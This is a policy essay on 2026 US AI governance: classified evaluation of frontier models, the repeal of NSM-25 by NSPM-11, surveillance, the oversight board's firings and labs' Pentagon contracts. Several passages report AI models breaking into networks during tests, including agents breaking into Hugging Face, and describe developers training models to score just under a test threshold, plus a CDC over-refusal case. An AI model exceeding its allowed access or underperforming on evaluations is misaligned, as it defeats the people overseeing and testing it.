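Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, made the fullest case against the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), published two weeks after Trump signed it. She accepts the need for cyber defence but objects that an intelligence agency built around secrecy will judge the most powerful AI systems and help choose which organizations get them first.

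Hickok compares this with how the government approves drugs, checks vehicle safety and issues environmental permits. In those fields, agencies rely on some combination of published criteria, public comment on proposed rules and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine. She finds that the order doesn't require unclassified summaries to Congress, gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor) and provides no way to get the criteria or results through a freedom of information request. Protect Democracy's experience so far supports her last point, even for records it had understood to be unclassified.

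The AP story makes a similar comparison, with car safety testing. Federal researchers crash cars into walls with dummies inside, analyse the data and publish it. Buyers can then compare cars, and a manufacturer with a bad result has a reason to improve. Nobody outside the government and the companies can use CAISI's recent tests to compare AI models.

The comparison has limits, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a bank's network could help an attacker, whereas nobody can use a crash-test rating to cause a crash. Hickok acknowledges this when she writes that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Another difference is that drug and car makers must follow the rules, while AI companies can withdraw from a voluntary review if they dislike what it reveals.

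Car testing also shows the risk of publishing too much. Volkswagen knew exactly how American regulators measured exhaust fumes, and programmed its diesel cars to recognize the test and pollute less during it. A secret test would have been harder to cheat, but secrecy would also have made it harder for outsiders to find out that the official results were wrong. University researchers helped to expose the fraud by measuring the fumes on ordinary roads, which they could do because anyone could obtain the cars and the legal limits were public.

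### The case for secrecy

The best argument for classified testing is that publishing a good test's questions and answers would mean publishing instructions for causing harm. To test whether a model can break into computers, testers may give it real software with flaws that the makers have not yet fixed. To test whether it can help with a biological weapon, they need to know the correct steps. A full account of how testers got around a model's safeguards would also serve as instructions, because others could immediately use the same method on the same model.

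Even a test score alone can help an attacker. Suppose the government announced that one of five popular models was far better than the rest at attacking water-treatment systems. Criminals would know which model to try, and a foreign intelligence service would know which one to steal. The announcement would be most dangerous in the weeks before release, when utilities would not yet have had time to prepare.

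Developers can also train to a test. If they have the questions, or if the questions get onto the web and into training data, a model can learn the answers without gaining the ability the test is supposed to measure. With most benchmarks, people worry that companies will inflate their scores, but Executive Order 14409 gives developers a reason to score low, because a high score can bring a government review and a delay. A developer that knew the threshold could train its model to score just below it, and then sell a model more capable than its score suggested.

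Finally, a voluntary system depends on companies trusting the government with unreleased products worth billions of dollars. If companies expected a public report to reveal weaknesses before they could fix them, some would stop cooperating, and officials would then know no more about those companies' products than the public does.

These are good reasons, and most of Hickok's examples don't rebut them. But they only support hiding particular kinds of information, and they apply much more strongly to some of what officials have withheld than to the rest.

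| Possible disclosure | Would it help attackers? | Could developers use it to game the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and working exploits | Yes | Yes |
| A model's detailed results before release | Yes | Somewhat |
| The exact score that triggers designation | Very little | Yes |
| A general description of the criteria | Very little | Very little |
| How many models officials tested, designated or delayed | No | No |
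| Names of trusted partners | Perhaps, as targets for theft | No |
| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | Very little | They could game selection, not the test |
| A classified report to Congress | Not unless it leaked | No |
| The legal authority for the review | No | No |

Officials could disclose some information about their reviews without giving attackers anything they could use. For example, they could announce that they consider a model dangerous if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without expert help. This would explain the purpose of the review to the public without revealing to developers which score to avoid. Officials could also publish a yearly count of models reviewed and problems fixed before release.

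Reports to Congress are easier still, because legislators on the intelligence committees already receive classified briefings and can be told without publishing anything. The legal basis for the programme is also unrelated to what a model can do. Lawyers may have a separate reason to keep their advice to the president confidential, but the White House can still state which law it relies on.

Timing also matters, because a flaw in a bank's software is much less dangerous to reveal after the bank has repaired it. In August 2026, about six weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on how they had done it. Two independent evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts on the same day. This is evidence that people can explain quite alarming behaviour in public fairly soon, and that others can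 then check the explanation, although an account of one incident is not the same as a test of what a model could do to a power grid.

### Can harmless facts add up to a secret?

A defender of secrecy could reply that an adversary might combine many individually harmless disclosures to learn something damaging. The number of models tested, a description of the criteria and a few partners' names might together reveal what the government is worried about. Intelligence agencies have long made this argument, and AI strengthens it, since a model can read thousands of documents and find connections that a human analyst would miss.

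The Pentagon has already applied it to a much larger body of information. Congress created an office in 1983 to judge whether weapons work before the military buys them in bulk. On July 30, 2026, the office removed links to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports from its public website. The Ukrainian news report *Пентагон закрив доступ до звітів про випробування зброї*, from 24 Канал, says the Pentagon feared that adversaries would use AI to exploit the data. ThreatCluster's *Pentagon Removes 25 Years of Weapons Testing Reports to Enhance Security*, a summary of coverage by Federal News Network, gives the same explanation and adds that the Pentagon says it will still meet its legal duties.

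These reports cover weapons in general, so their removal did not hide tests of chatbots. It is relevant here because officials cited the power of AI as a reason to withdraw information that, as far as anyone has shown, people had read safely for decades. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, believes the removal breaks federal law. One statute requires an annual report that is unclassified and can be distributed without restriction, and another requires the Pentagon to make such reports to Congress public.

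It was also poorly executed as a security measure. POGO found that on August 17, more than two weeks later, anyone who had the files' addresses could still open them on the same website. POGO has since posted copies. A foreign intelligence service would presumably have saved the reports years ago, so the people most likely to lose access are journalists, researchers and soldiers' families.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, demanded an explanation from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. They wrote that the public reports help get serious faults fixed before service members are "harmed or killed" (quoted in Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The testing office had already lost more than half its staff the year before, and had cut the number of programmes it oversees from 251 to 152. The Pentagon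 was weakening the office for other reasons before anyone brought up AI.

The argument about combining facts has no clear limit, because almost any public record might help a sufficiently capable AI system guess something secret. To use the argument responsibly, officials would have to tell at least a judge or a congressional committee which secret a set of documents could reveal, and weigh that danger against the mistakes that people might catch if the documents were published.

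### Critics who want both testing and publication

Few of the people demanding more openness want the government to stop testing AI for dangerous abilities. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), Protect Democracy's account of its lawsuit, calls for rigorous testing of frontier models for safety and security. The group distrusts an administration that can decide in private which companies may release their products, especially after it punished Anthropic for refusing some military uses. Hickok would have preferred an order that built on CAISI's existing agreements and set a strong public standard for evaluation.

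The Federation of American Scientists has proposed changes that would leave the benchmark classified. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It wants the Defense Department to bring in government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standard. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements keep them from depending on AI developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

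This would probably make the tests better, though somewhat slower. It would do less to make them independent, because many of these centres work for the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA. If their assessments were classified too, the public would have to trust a second group of experts whose work it couldn't read.

The federation's other proposal deals with that problem more directly. NIST would publish the qualifications for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organization does. A rural hospital could then see whether it was eligible, and a rejected company could argue that officials had misapplied their own rules. The benchmark would remain secret, but the government would have to explain how it decides who gets to use the most powerful models first.

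## Has the security framing widened surveillance?

Critics who blame the security turn for more surveillance may mean that the US government gained new legal powers to watch people, that it removed limits on powers it already had, or that AI made those powers cheaper to use. The evidence is strongest that the government removed limits. In June 2026 President Trump repealed the most detailed rules on how American security agencies may use AI, and left officials to write a replacement they did not have to publish. The government has gained few new powers since 2024, and an important surveillance law lapsed a week after the repeal. AI has very probably made surveillance cheaper, but agencies publish too little to show by how much.

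### Two sets of rules

In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memorandum, M-24-10, that required federal agencies using AI to list their systems, manage the risks and notify people whom a system had negatively affected. The rules did not apply to national security systems, which are broadly those that agencies use for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information.

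*Comment of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center* (2024) warned that this could create a "two-tiered approach", with only weak protections where national security was involved. The two groups sent it on July 1 to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Agencies were seeking to use AI to help choose surveillance targets and decide whom to search at the border, so the weakest rules would apply to some of the most serious decisions. The people affected could do little about mistakes. Americans can find out whether they are on the No Fly List, but the government can withhold its reasons, and it won't confirm whether they are on other watch lists.

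The two groups asked the board to investigate five uses of AI: analysing private communications and social media, screening travellers and immigrants, recognizing faces, picking targets for lethal strikes, and protecting crowded places. They wanted the board to call for halting any system that was untested, unreliable or too dangerous to civil liberties. They also wanted it to publish as much as it could, citing estimates that the government could safely disclose 50% to 90% of its classified documents.

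In the same month, 12 organizations and three experts wrote to two senior White House officials about the national security memorandum that Biden was preparing. Their letter, which is on the Brennan Center's website, asked Biden to apply the standards of M-24-10 to security agencies too. They wanted him to ban or heavily restrict mass surveillance, predictive policing, emotion recognition, risk scoring and social media monitoring. They also wanted narrow waivers, regular reports to Congress and an outside overseer, because security agencies should not "grade [their] own homework".

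Their practical argument was that agencies often use one system for several purposes. Border officials might monitor a port of entry both to enforce immigration law and to look for terrorists, and it was unclear which rules would cover the software. An agency that preferred the looser rules would have a reason to emphasize the security purpose.

The exemption predates the security turn, however. In 2022 Congress excused the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from publishing lists of their AI systems, and Biden's 2023 order on AI left national security uses to be handled separately. American governments have long given security agencies their own rules, and officials did the same with AI while they were still talking mostly about safety.

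### The ACLU's lawsuit against the NSA

According to the ACLU (2024), the NSA has used AI to gather information on foreign governments, process human language, look for threats on computer networks and monitor its own analysts. In March 2024 the ACLU requested the agency's AI studies and plans under the Freedom of Information Act, and it sued the following month after the government failed to release them. FedScoop's *ACLU seeks AI records from NSA, Defense Department in new lawsuit* lists the documents the ACLU sought, including an October 2022 evaluation by two inspectors general and several internal roadmaps.

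Mealey's *Parties* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the parties to this lawsuit and a related one told the courts that they were still discussing some requests or that agencies were already producing records. The Defense Department's inspector general now offers a copy of *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in an online reading room, although the entry for the document still describes it as classified. The office does not give a release date or say whether the lawsuit prompted the release.

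If the lawsuit did lead to the release, the ACLU obtained a report about the NSA's AI as it was before ChatGPT. Freedom of information requests can show how an agency used a technology some years ago, but they are a poor way to check on a technology that changes every few months.

### What Biden's officials prohibited

Biden issued NSM-25 in October 2024 mainly to get security agencies using more AI. But he also wrote that the government must protect "human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, and safety", according to the American Presidency Project's text. The accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) turned that aim into rules.

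It prohibited nine uses. Agencies could not use AI to profile or track people "based solely on" their exercise of rights such as free speech, to infer someone's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason, or to make the final decision on someone's immigration status. They also could not remove humans from decisions critical to the use of nuclear weapons. Some of the bans added little because they covered only conduct that was already unlawful, such as "unlawfully" suppressing free speech.

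Other uses were allowed but presumed to be "high-impact". One was labelling someone a terrorist or other security threat in a way that could affect the person's liberty, job or immigration status. Before using such a system, an agency had to do the following:

- Assess its benefits and risks, and not use it unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks.
- Test it in realistic conditions.
- Get an evaluation from someone not directly involved in developing it, where practicable.
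- Look for unlawful discrimination, including differences in accuracy between demographic groups.
- Train staff not to rely on it too much, and make particular people accountable for its decisions.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these steps for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if that step would seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had to publish the total number of waivers every year.

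The civil-society groups therefore got much of the testing they had asked for and a list of banned uses, but the list did not include mass surveillance, predictive policing or social media monitoring. Agencies had to send their inventories of high-impact systems to the White House rather than publish them. Most of the people checking on an agency would still work for it.

In November 2024 the EFF objected to the idea of security agencies using private companies' models. People already struggle to learn how a company's model was used to reach a decision about them, and the EFF expected agencies' secrecy to make such decisions even harder to challenge. This is a reasonable criticism of a framework whose rules on notice and appeal covered only federal staff, service members and people with a government job offer. Most people had no right under it to find out whether a model had been used to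 make a decision about them.

The agencies had until April 2025, three months into Trump's second term, to start following the required steps, a period of 180 days. The public has little evidence of how well they complied. The rules that Trump repealed were detailed, but agencies may not have fully applied them.

### What Trump changed

The *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The table compares the two memoranda.

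| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine specific uses, with room for agencies to add more | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance |
| High-impact uses | Seven kinds of activity, including labelling people as threats | No such category |
| Minimum risk practices | Impact assessments, realistic tests, checks for discrimination, human oversight and monitoring | A general duty to test systems and keep them reliable and controllable, with a fuller policy due in 90 days |
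| Waivers | Excuse an agency from a safeguard for up to a year, renewable | Let an agency keep a supplier it would otherwise have to drop, for up to a year |
| Reporting | Yearly inventories for the White House, a yearly oversight report and a public count of waivers | Reports to the White House on supplier waivers, with other reporting left to the coming policy |
| Whose rights | Human and civil rights generally, with some rules specific to "U.S. persons" | Constitutional protections, and the privacy of "American citizens" |

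The broadly worded ban on unlawful surveillance adds almost nothing, because such surveillance was already illegal. Biden's ban on profiling people solely for their political activity was more useful, because it was a specific rule that an employee could cite without having to prove that a programme broke the law.

Under NSM-25, an agency could get a waiver to skip a test for discrimination. Waivers now have almost the opposite purpose. Under NSPM-11, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, unless they get a waiver. One of those policies is that no supplier should be able to block the use of an AI system that the military or intelligence services depend on.

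EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights because it gives agencies little information on how to protect those rights and no framework like the one Trump repealed. EPIC also objects to the memorandum's references to "American citizens", since constitutional rights and privacy laws protect many noncitizens too.

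The complaint about citizenship identifies a real danger. An employee who reads the memorandum as a guide to whose privacy matters may take less care with a permanent resident's data. The memorandum cannot override a law that protects permanent residents, however, and Trump told officials to carry it out consistently with applicable law.

EPIC was right in June that the framework was missing, though Trump had ordered officials in NSPM-11 to write a replacement by September 3. He wanted it to match the civilian AI rules as closely as possible, "to the extent appropriate". Those rules are now in OMB's M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10 in 2025. For high-impact uses, they still require tests, impact assessments and an opportunity to appeal. If officials copied them faithfully, the new policy could be better than Biden's framework for someone a system wrongly identifies as a threat. But NSPM-11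 did not require them to publish the policy, and it called for a classified annex.

Trump gave security reasons for this. He wrote that previous administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" and made agencies dependent on single suppliers. He also wrote that competitors used AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted to protect the systems from foreign theft and manipulation.

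Biden's framework created work, and an agency with an urgent mission might resent having to assess each new tool. But Trump did not name any tool that the framework had delayed, and chief AI officers could already waive a step that got in the way of critical operations. Concern about dependence on one supplier is a good reason to buy from several, but it is irrelevant to whether to test a model for discrimination.

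In April 2025 the same administration rewrote the civilian rules but kept the required tests and assessments. Fourteen months later, in NSPM-11, it repealed the equivalent rules for security agencies before it had a replacement. General hostility to Biden's regulations does not explain the difference, because it would apply to both sets of rules. NSPM-11 is therefore better evidence against the security turn than the changes at NIST, where officials were mostly fighting diversity policies. If the September policy restored the safeguards, though, the difference lasted only three months.

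### From purchased data to a profile

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to find people in an American city who might attack a power station. It buys browsing histories and a year of phone location records, then asks a language model to write a profile of each phone's owner and rate how dangerous the person seems.

Government agencies interpret the law as letting them buy location records without a warrant from data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of someone's location records, but it did not decide whether the government can buy similar records from a broker. A Defense Department manual on intelligence counts information that the public can buy as "publicly available". Civil-liberties groups call these warrantless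 purchases the data broker loophole. The House of Representatives voted to close it in April 2024, but the Senate did not take up the bill.

Some internal rules apply. Since 1981, a presidential order has required intelligence agencies to follow procedures approved by the attorney general when they collect information about Americans. In May 2024, the Director of National Intelligence also told them to consider extra safeguards for sensitive purchased data, such as limits on who can search it. NSPM-11 does not mention that policy, which predates NSM-25. Neither memorandum prohibited buying the data.

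Next, the agency has to attach names to the data. Brokers often sell location data under a phone's advertising number, but the owner is usually easy to identify if the phone is at one house every night and one office every weekday. A language model can then compare the browsing history with public records and write a summary. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records that agencies can keep about how people exercise their First Amendment rights, but it covers only citizens and permanent residents and has an exception for authorized law enforcement. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, argues that the law urgently needs wider coverage and independent oversight, now that access to data is practically limitless.

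The profiles' content could have broken Biden's rules. If the agency had chosen people only because their phones had been at a climate protest, it would have been profiling them "based solely on" protected activity, which the rules banned. If it had chosen only protesters who had also searched for maps of power lines, it could have argued that the ban did not apply. The framework also prohibited agencies from inferring someone's religion from biometric data alone, such as a face, but this did not cover inferring it from weekly visits to a mosque, because location data is not biometric.

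Biden's rules would have mattered most when the model rated how dangerous people were. A rating that significantly influenced whom the agency labelled a threat would have counted as high-impact, so the agency would have had to test the model, compare its accuracy for different groups and make someone accountable. Under NSPM-11 alone, the agency must still test the model and obey the law, but the memorandum does not require it to check whether the model gives Muslims higher ratings for the same behaviour. The September policy may require this if it resembles the civilian rules.

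Those tests would be valuable because the people the agency is looking for are so rare. Suppose the data covers 100,000 people, ten of whom are planning an attack, and the model classifies 99% of people correctly. It would probably find all ten, but it would also flag about 1,000 innocent people, who would make up about 99% of everyone flagged. A model with high accuracy can therefore be nearly useless for this job, and the agency would learn this only by testing it under realistic conditions.

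Finally, officials act on the list. They might question people, search them at the border or look for their names in other databases. Someone on the list would probably never find out why. Anyone who did could not sue under either memorandum, because both presidents stated that theirs created no enforceable rights. A lawsuit would have to rely on the Constitution or a statute such as the Privacy Act.

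The agency could have carried out most of this plan under Biden, but only after more checks. NSPM-11 removed several of those checks, any of which might have shown an official that the plan was bad. It did not legalize a kind of surveillance that NSM-25 had ruled out.

### The oversight board

The ACLU and the Brennan Center had wanted the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to watch for such problems. They told the board in 2024 that no other body in the executive branch could independently examine security agencies' AI. Congress designed the board to have five Senate-confirmed members from both parties. In January 2025 the administration asked two of the board's Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign, and then fired them without giving a cause. Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025) records that this left the board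 with one Republican member and no quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to make formal decisions.

A federal judge, Reggie Walton, ruled in May 2025 that the firings were illegal. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes him as writing that unlimited power to fire members would make them "beholden to the very authority" the board oversees. The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his ruling while it considered the case. It then postponed the argument until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, about a fired member of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

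According to Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026), the Supreme Court's decision ended the legal protection that kept members of independent agencies from being fired. The appeal over the privacy board was still open on November 13, 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court to side with the board. Even if LeBlanc and Felten win, the board will have spent nearly two years without them while agencies adopted much more capable models.

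The firings did a lot to weaken oversight of security agencies, but they are poor evidence of the security framing's effects. Trump also fired members of agencies that deal with trade and labour, and he claimed the same power over all of them. He would probably have tried to control the privacy board even if nobody had called AI a security matter.

### Did the government gain new powers?

Most American disputes over surveillance law concern Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It let intelligence agencies make US communications companies hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners believed to be abroad, without a court order for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. They also collected messages from Americans who were in touch with a target, and the FBI could search for those messages without a warrant.

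Congress expanded this power once in the relevant period, when it renewed Section 702 for two years in April 2024. *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes the extensive amendments. One widened the range of companies that had to cooperate, and another made it easier to search the data when vetting foreigners who wanted to visit the United States. But Congress also tightened the FBI's rules for searching Americans' data. Lawmakers mainly argued about terrorism, spying and privacy, as they had at earlier renewals, and the AI debate had little to do with the expansion.

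Two years later, on June 11, 2026, the House failed to extend the law, and Congress's sunset clause repealed it the next day. Collection continued because the secret court that oversees the programme had approved another year of it in March. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) pointed out before the deadline that collection would continue, to counter claims that the government was about to lose its foreign surveillance.

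The Brennan Center calculates that the court's approval will run out on March 17, 2027. After that, agencies will generally need an individual court order for each target, and they will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) reports that two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have intelligence agencies draft an executive order, "if necessary", that would authorize surveillance to fill the gap. With such an order, the president would be claiming a new power without a vote in Congress.

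The government still wants the old law back. In November the Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general and the director of the CIA warned Congress that further delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad. The government has said that more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief, his morning intelligence summary, relies on information from Section 702. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to add an extension to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrives, because its Democratic majority would probably reform the law. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, support renewal before then.

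The EFF and more than 25 other groups oppose including Section 702 in the defence bill. In a letter on November 12, they asked Congress to require a warrant before officials search for Americans' messages, and to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. As of November 18, negotiators had not settled whether the bill would include Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A warrant requirement would protect only Americans, so agencies could still search the messages of people in other countries without a warrant.

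In the Copenhagen School's terms, officials said lives were at stake and their audience did not accept the claim, at least for the time being. This counts against the idea that Congress will grant any surveillance power a president justifies by national security. The two AI memorandums created no new powers either. A president can tell agencies how to use their existing authority, but only Congress can authorize them to make a company hand over its customers' emails.

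### Has AI made surveillance cheaper?

Agencies have long collected far more data than their staff could read. If an analyst needs two hours to write a profile of one person, then 100,000 profiles take 200,000 hours, or about a year's work for 100 analysts. No agency would spend that much time on people it had no reason to suspect. A language model could draft the same profiles in days. Limits on analysts' time used to protect most people's privacy, even where the law did not, and AI removes much of that protection.

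The agencies intend to use AI widely. In 2021, a national commission on AI recommended that they aim for "ubiquitous AI integration in each stage of the intelligence lifecycle", which the ACLU and the Brennan Center cited as a sign of what was coming. Five years later, Trump told agencies in NSPM-11 to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". He also gave them 120 days to start exchanging AI data and models with each other, which could make it easier to combine one agency's purchased data with another's records.

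The best public statistics on searches of Americans' data do not show a matching rise. The FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, although they were lower in 2024, at 5,518. Rules seem to have influenced this number more than technology did, since the FBI tightened its approval procedures and Congress wrote them into law in 2024. This is encouraging for people who want limits on AI, because it suggests that agencies search less when somebody has to approve each search and publish the total.

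But the statistics count searches, and an AI system could extract much more information from each one. They also leave out purchased data, for which agencies publish no comparable total. If officials found it easier to buy an American's location history than to get approval for a search, the published number would fall while surveillance increased.

Surveillance would have become cheaper even without the security turn, because companies built language models for commercial reasons and agencies were using AI long before 2024. Presidents affect how quickly agencies adopt the models and what checks they must complete first. Trump used national security to justify faster adoption and fewer checks. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance of Americans with its models suggests that the company considered the danger realistic.

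### Police and the Home Office in Britain

AISI's published work on crime does not describe a tool for police to identify or track suspects, or an AISI test that cleared one for use. AISI could have become a supplier of surveillance tools, because its criminal misuse team works with the Home Office, which is responsible for policing and immigration in Britain.

The Home Office has expanded surveillance through other programmes. In August 2025 it announced that seven police forces would get ten more vans with live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watch list. Ministers presented the vans as a way to catch wanted offenders. The government did not need AISI's new name or remit to buy the vans, and police in London and South Wales had been using the technology for years before AISI existed.

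## How did frontier labs come to work for the military, and what limits could they keep?

At the start of 2024, OpenAI's rules banned military use of its models, and Google had promised not to build AI for weapons. By mid-2025 both companies had dropped these commitments, and the Pentagon had hired them, along with Anthropic and xAI, to build military prototypes. Critics of the security turn are right that frontier labs became defence contractors. It is less clear whether a lab that takes such work can still refuse parts of it. Anthropic refused two uses of its models in February 2026 and lost the Pentagon as a customer, while its rivals signed contracts that seem to leave most decisions about acceptable use to the government.

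### How the bans disappeared

OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses in January 2024. It kept a rule against using its models to harm people or develop weapons, but said that some national security work, such as cybersecurity research for the Pentagon, fitted its mission. That December it partnered with Anduril, a weapons company, to improve systems that defend American forces against drones. OpenAI presented the work as defensive, but software that helps soldiers decide which drone to shoot down is part of a weapon system, so the deal stretched OpenAI's rule against developing weapons.

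After employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google promised in 2018 not to use AI for technologies whose main purpose was to injure people or for surveillance that broke international norms. It removed both commitments in February 2025. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that like-minded companies and governments should work together on national security.

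Anthropic loosened its rules through exceptions. In June 2024 it began letting selected government agencies use Claude, its AI model, to analyse foreign intelligence. In November it announced a partnership with Amazon and Palantir, a data company with large defence contracts, to supply Claude to intelligence and defence agencies. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and by January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

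The companies usually gave security reasons for these changes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long argued that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves against autocracies. OpenAI changed its policy nine months before President Biden issued NSM-25, so the memorandum can't have caused that change. The Pentagon is also an enormous customer, and a company that refused military work would have left the business to its competitors.

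The four labs' contracts became public in July 2025. Bowden (2025), in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, reports that each was worth up to $200 million over two years. But according to an analysis relayed by the journalist Jack Poulson, the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million under OpenAI's contract, less than it paid the company to train staff at US Cyber Command. The contracts gave the labs a way into the military, but the labs may have earned little from them by then.

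### What the 2025 contracts required

Outsiders knew little about the contract terms until September 2026, when the investigative news outlet The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The article draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, from a freedom of information lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", and these became the basis for AI tools on the military's classified networks.

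Much of the work was advice. A clause in all four contracts allowed the Pentagon to tell the companies about its missions, the threats it faced and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would report on how their newest models performed and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Google was to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and teach seminars on using it responsibly. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies were to join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis.

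The companies also agreed to hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would predict the dangers of their own future models. The contracts describe frontier labs as having "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of coming advances in the technology. The Pentagon hoped their forecasts would help it "avoid strategic surprise".

Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, called this arrangement a conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that the labs had so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and had favoured risks that suited them, such as an AI arms race. She also pointed out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had recently broken into other companies' networks during tests, and questioned whether such labs were fit to help design safeguards.

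The labs' incentives support her argument. Warning of an arms race gives the Pentagon a reason to buy more AI, and a company that predicts its next model will fail in combat may lose a sale. But nobody outside a lab knows much about its unreleased models, so the Pentagon should ask the labs about them. It also doesn't rely entirely on the companies' word. Lin found that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, and that Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. The conflict of interest is therefore more serious when labs advise on strategy and future dangers, which nobody can test yet, than when they deliver a finished model.

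Google said in 2025 that its work would help the Pentagon "effectively address defense challenges". Google, Anthropic and xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions about their contracts. OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said the company's tools "support legitimate national security work", including cyber defence, and refuse requests that go beyond its published limits.

How often those tools should refuse requests was in dispute. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document that called for OpenAI to provide "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said it had rejected this wording and that the document was a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then retracted that. A separate document, signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI had agreed to that version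 of the contract, but the Pentagon also says the phrase is in no active contract with the company. The next version has the same heading, but all the text beneath it is redacted.

The papers at least show that someone at the Pentagon wanted such a model. Khlaaf took "minimal refusal" to mean few or no safeguards. There is also an ordinary reason to want fewer refusals. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A public health agency has good reason to ask about dangerous diseases, and an army has good reason to ask about explosives, so neither can use a model with exactly the same safeguards as a public chatbot. The released text lacks the important detail of which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove.

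### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", which would let the military use the model for any legal purpose, without limits set by Anthropic. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general policy, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language in all of the department's contracts for AI services.

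Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. The law would not reliably have prevented either use. Agencies can already profile Americans using data bought from brokers, and no federal statute bans autonomous weapons. The main rule on such weapons is a Pentagon directive that calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

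Amodei had different reasons for the two limits. He told Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, that the law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought Claude was too unreliable and its mistakes could kill people. In a public statement on February 26, he called some uses "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". That objection would weaken if the models became more reliable.

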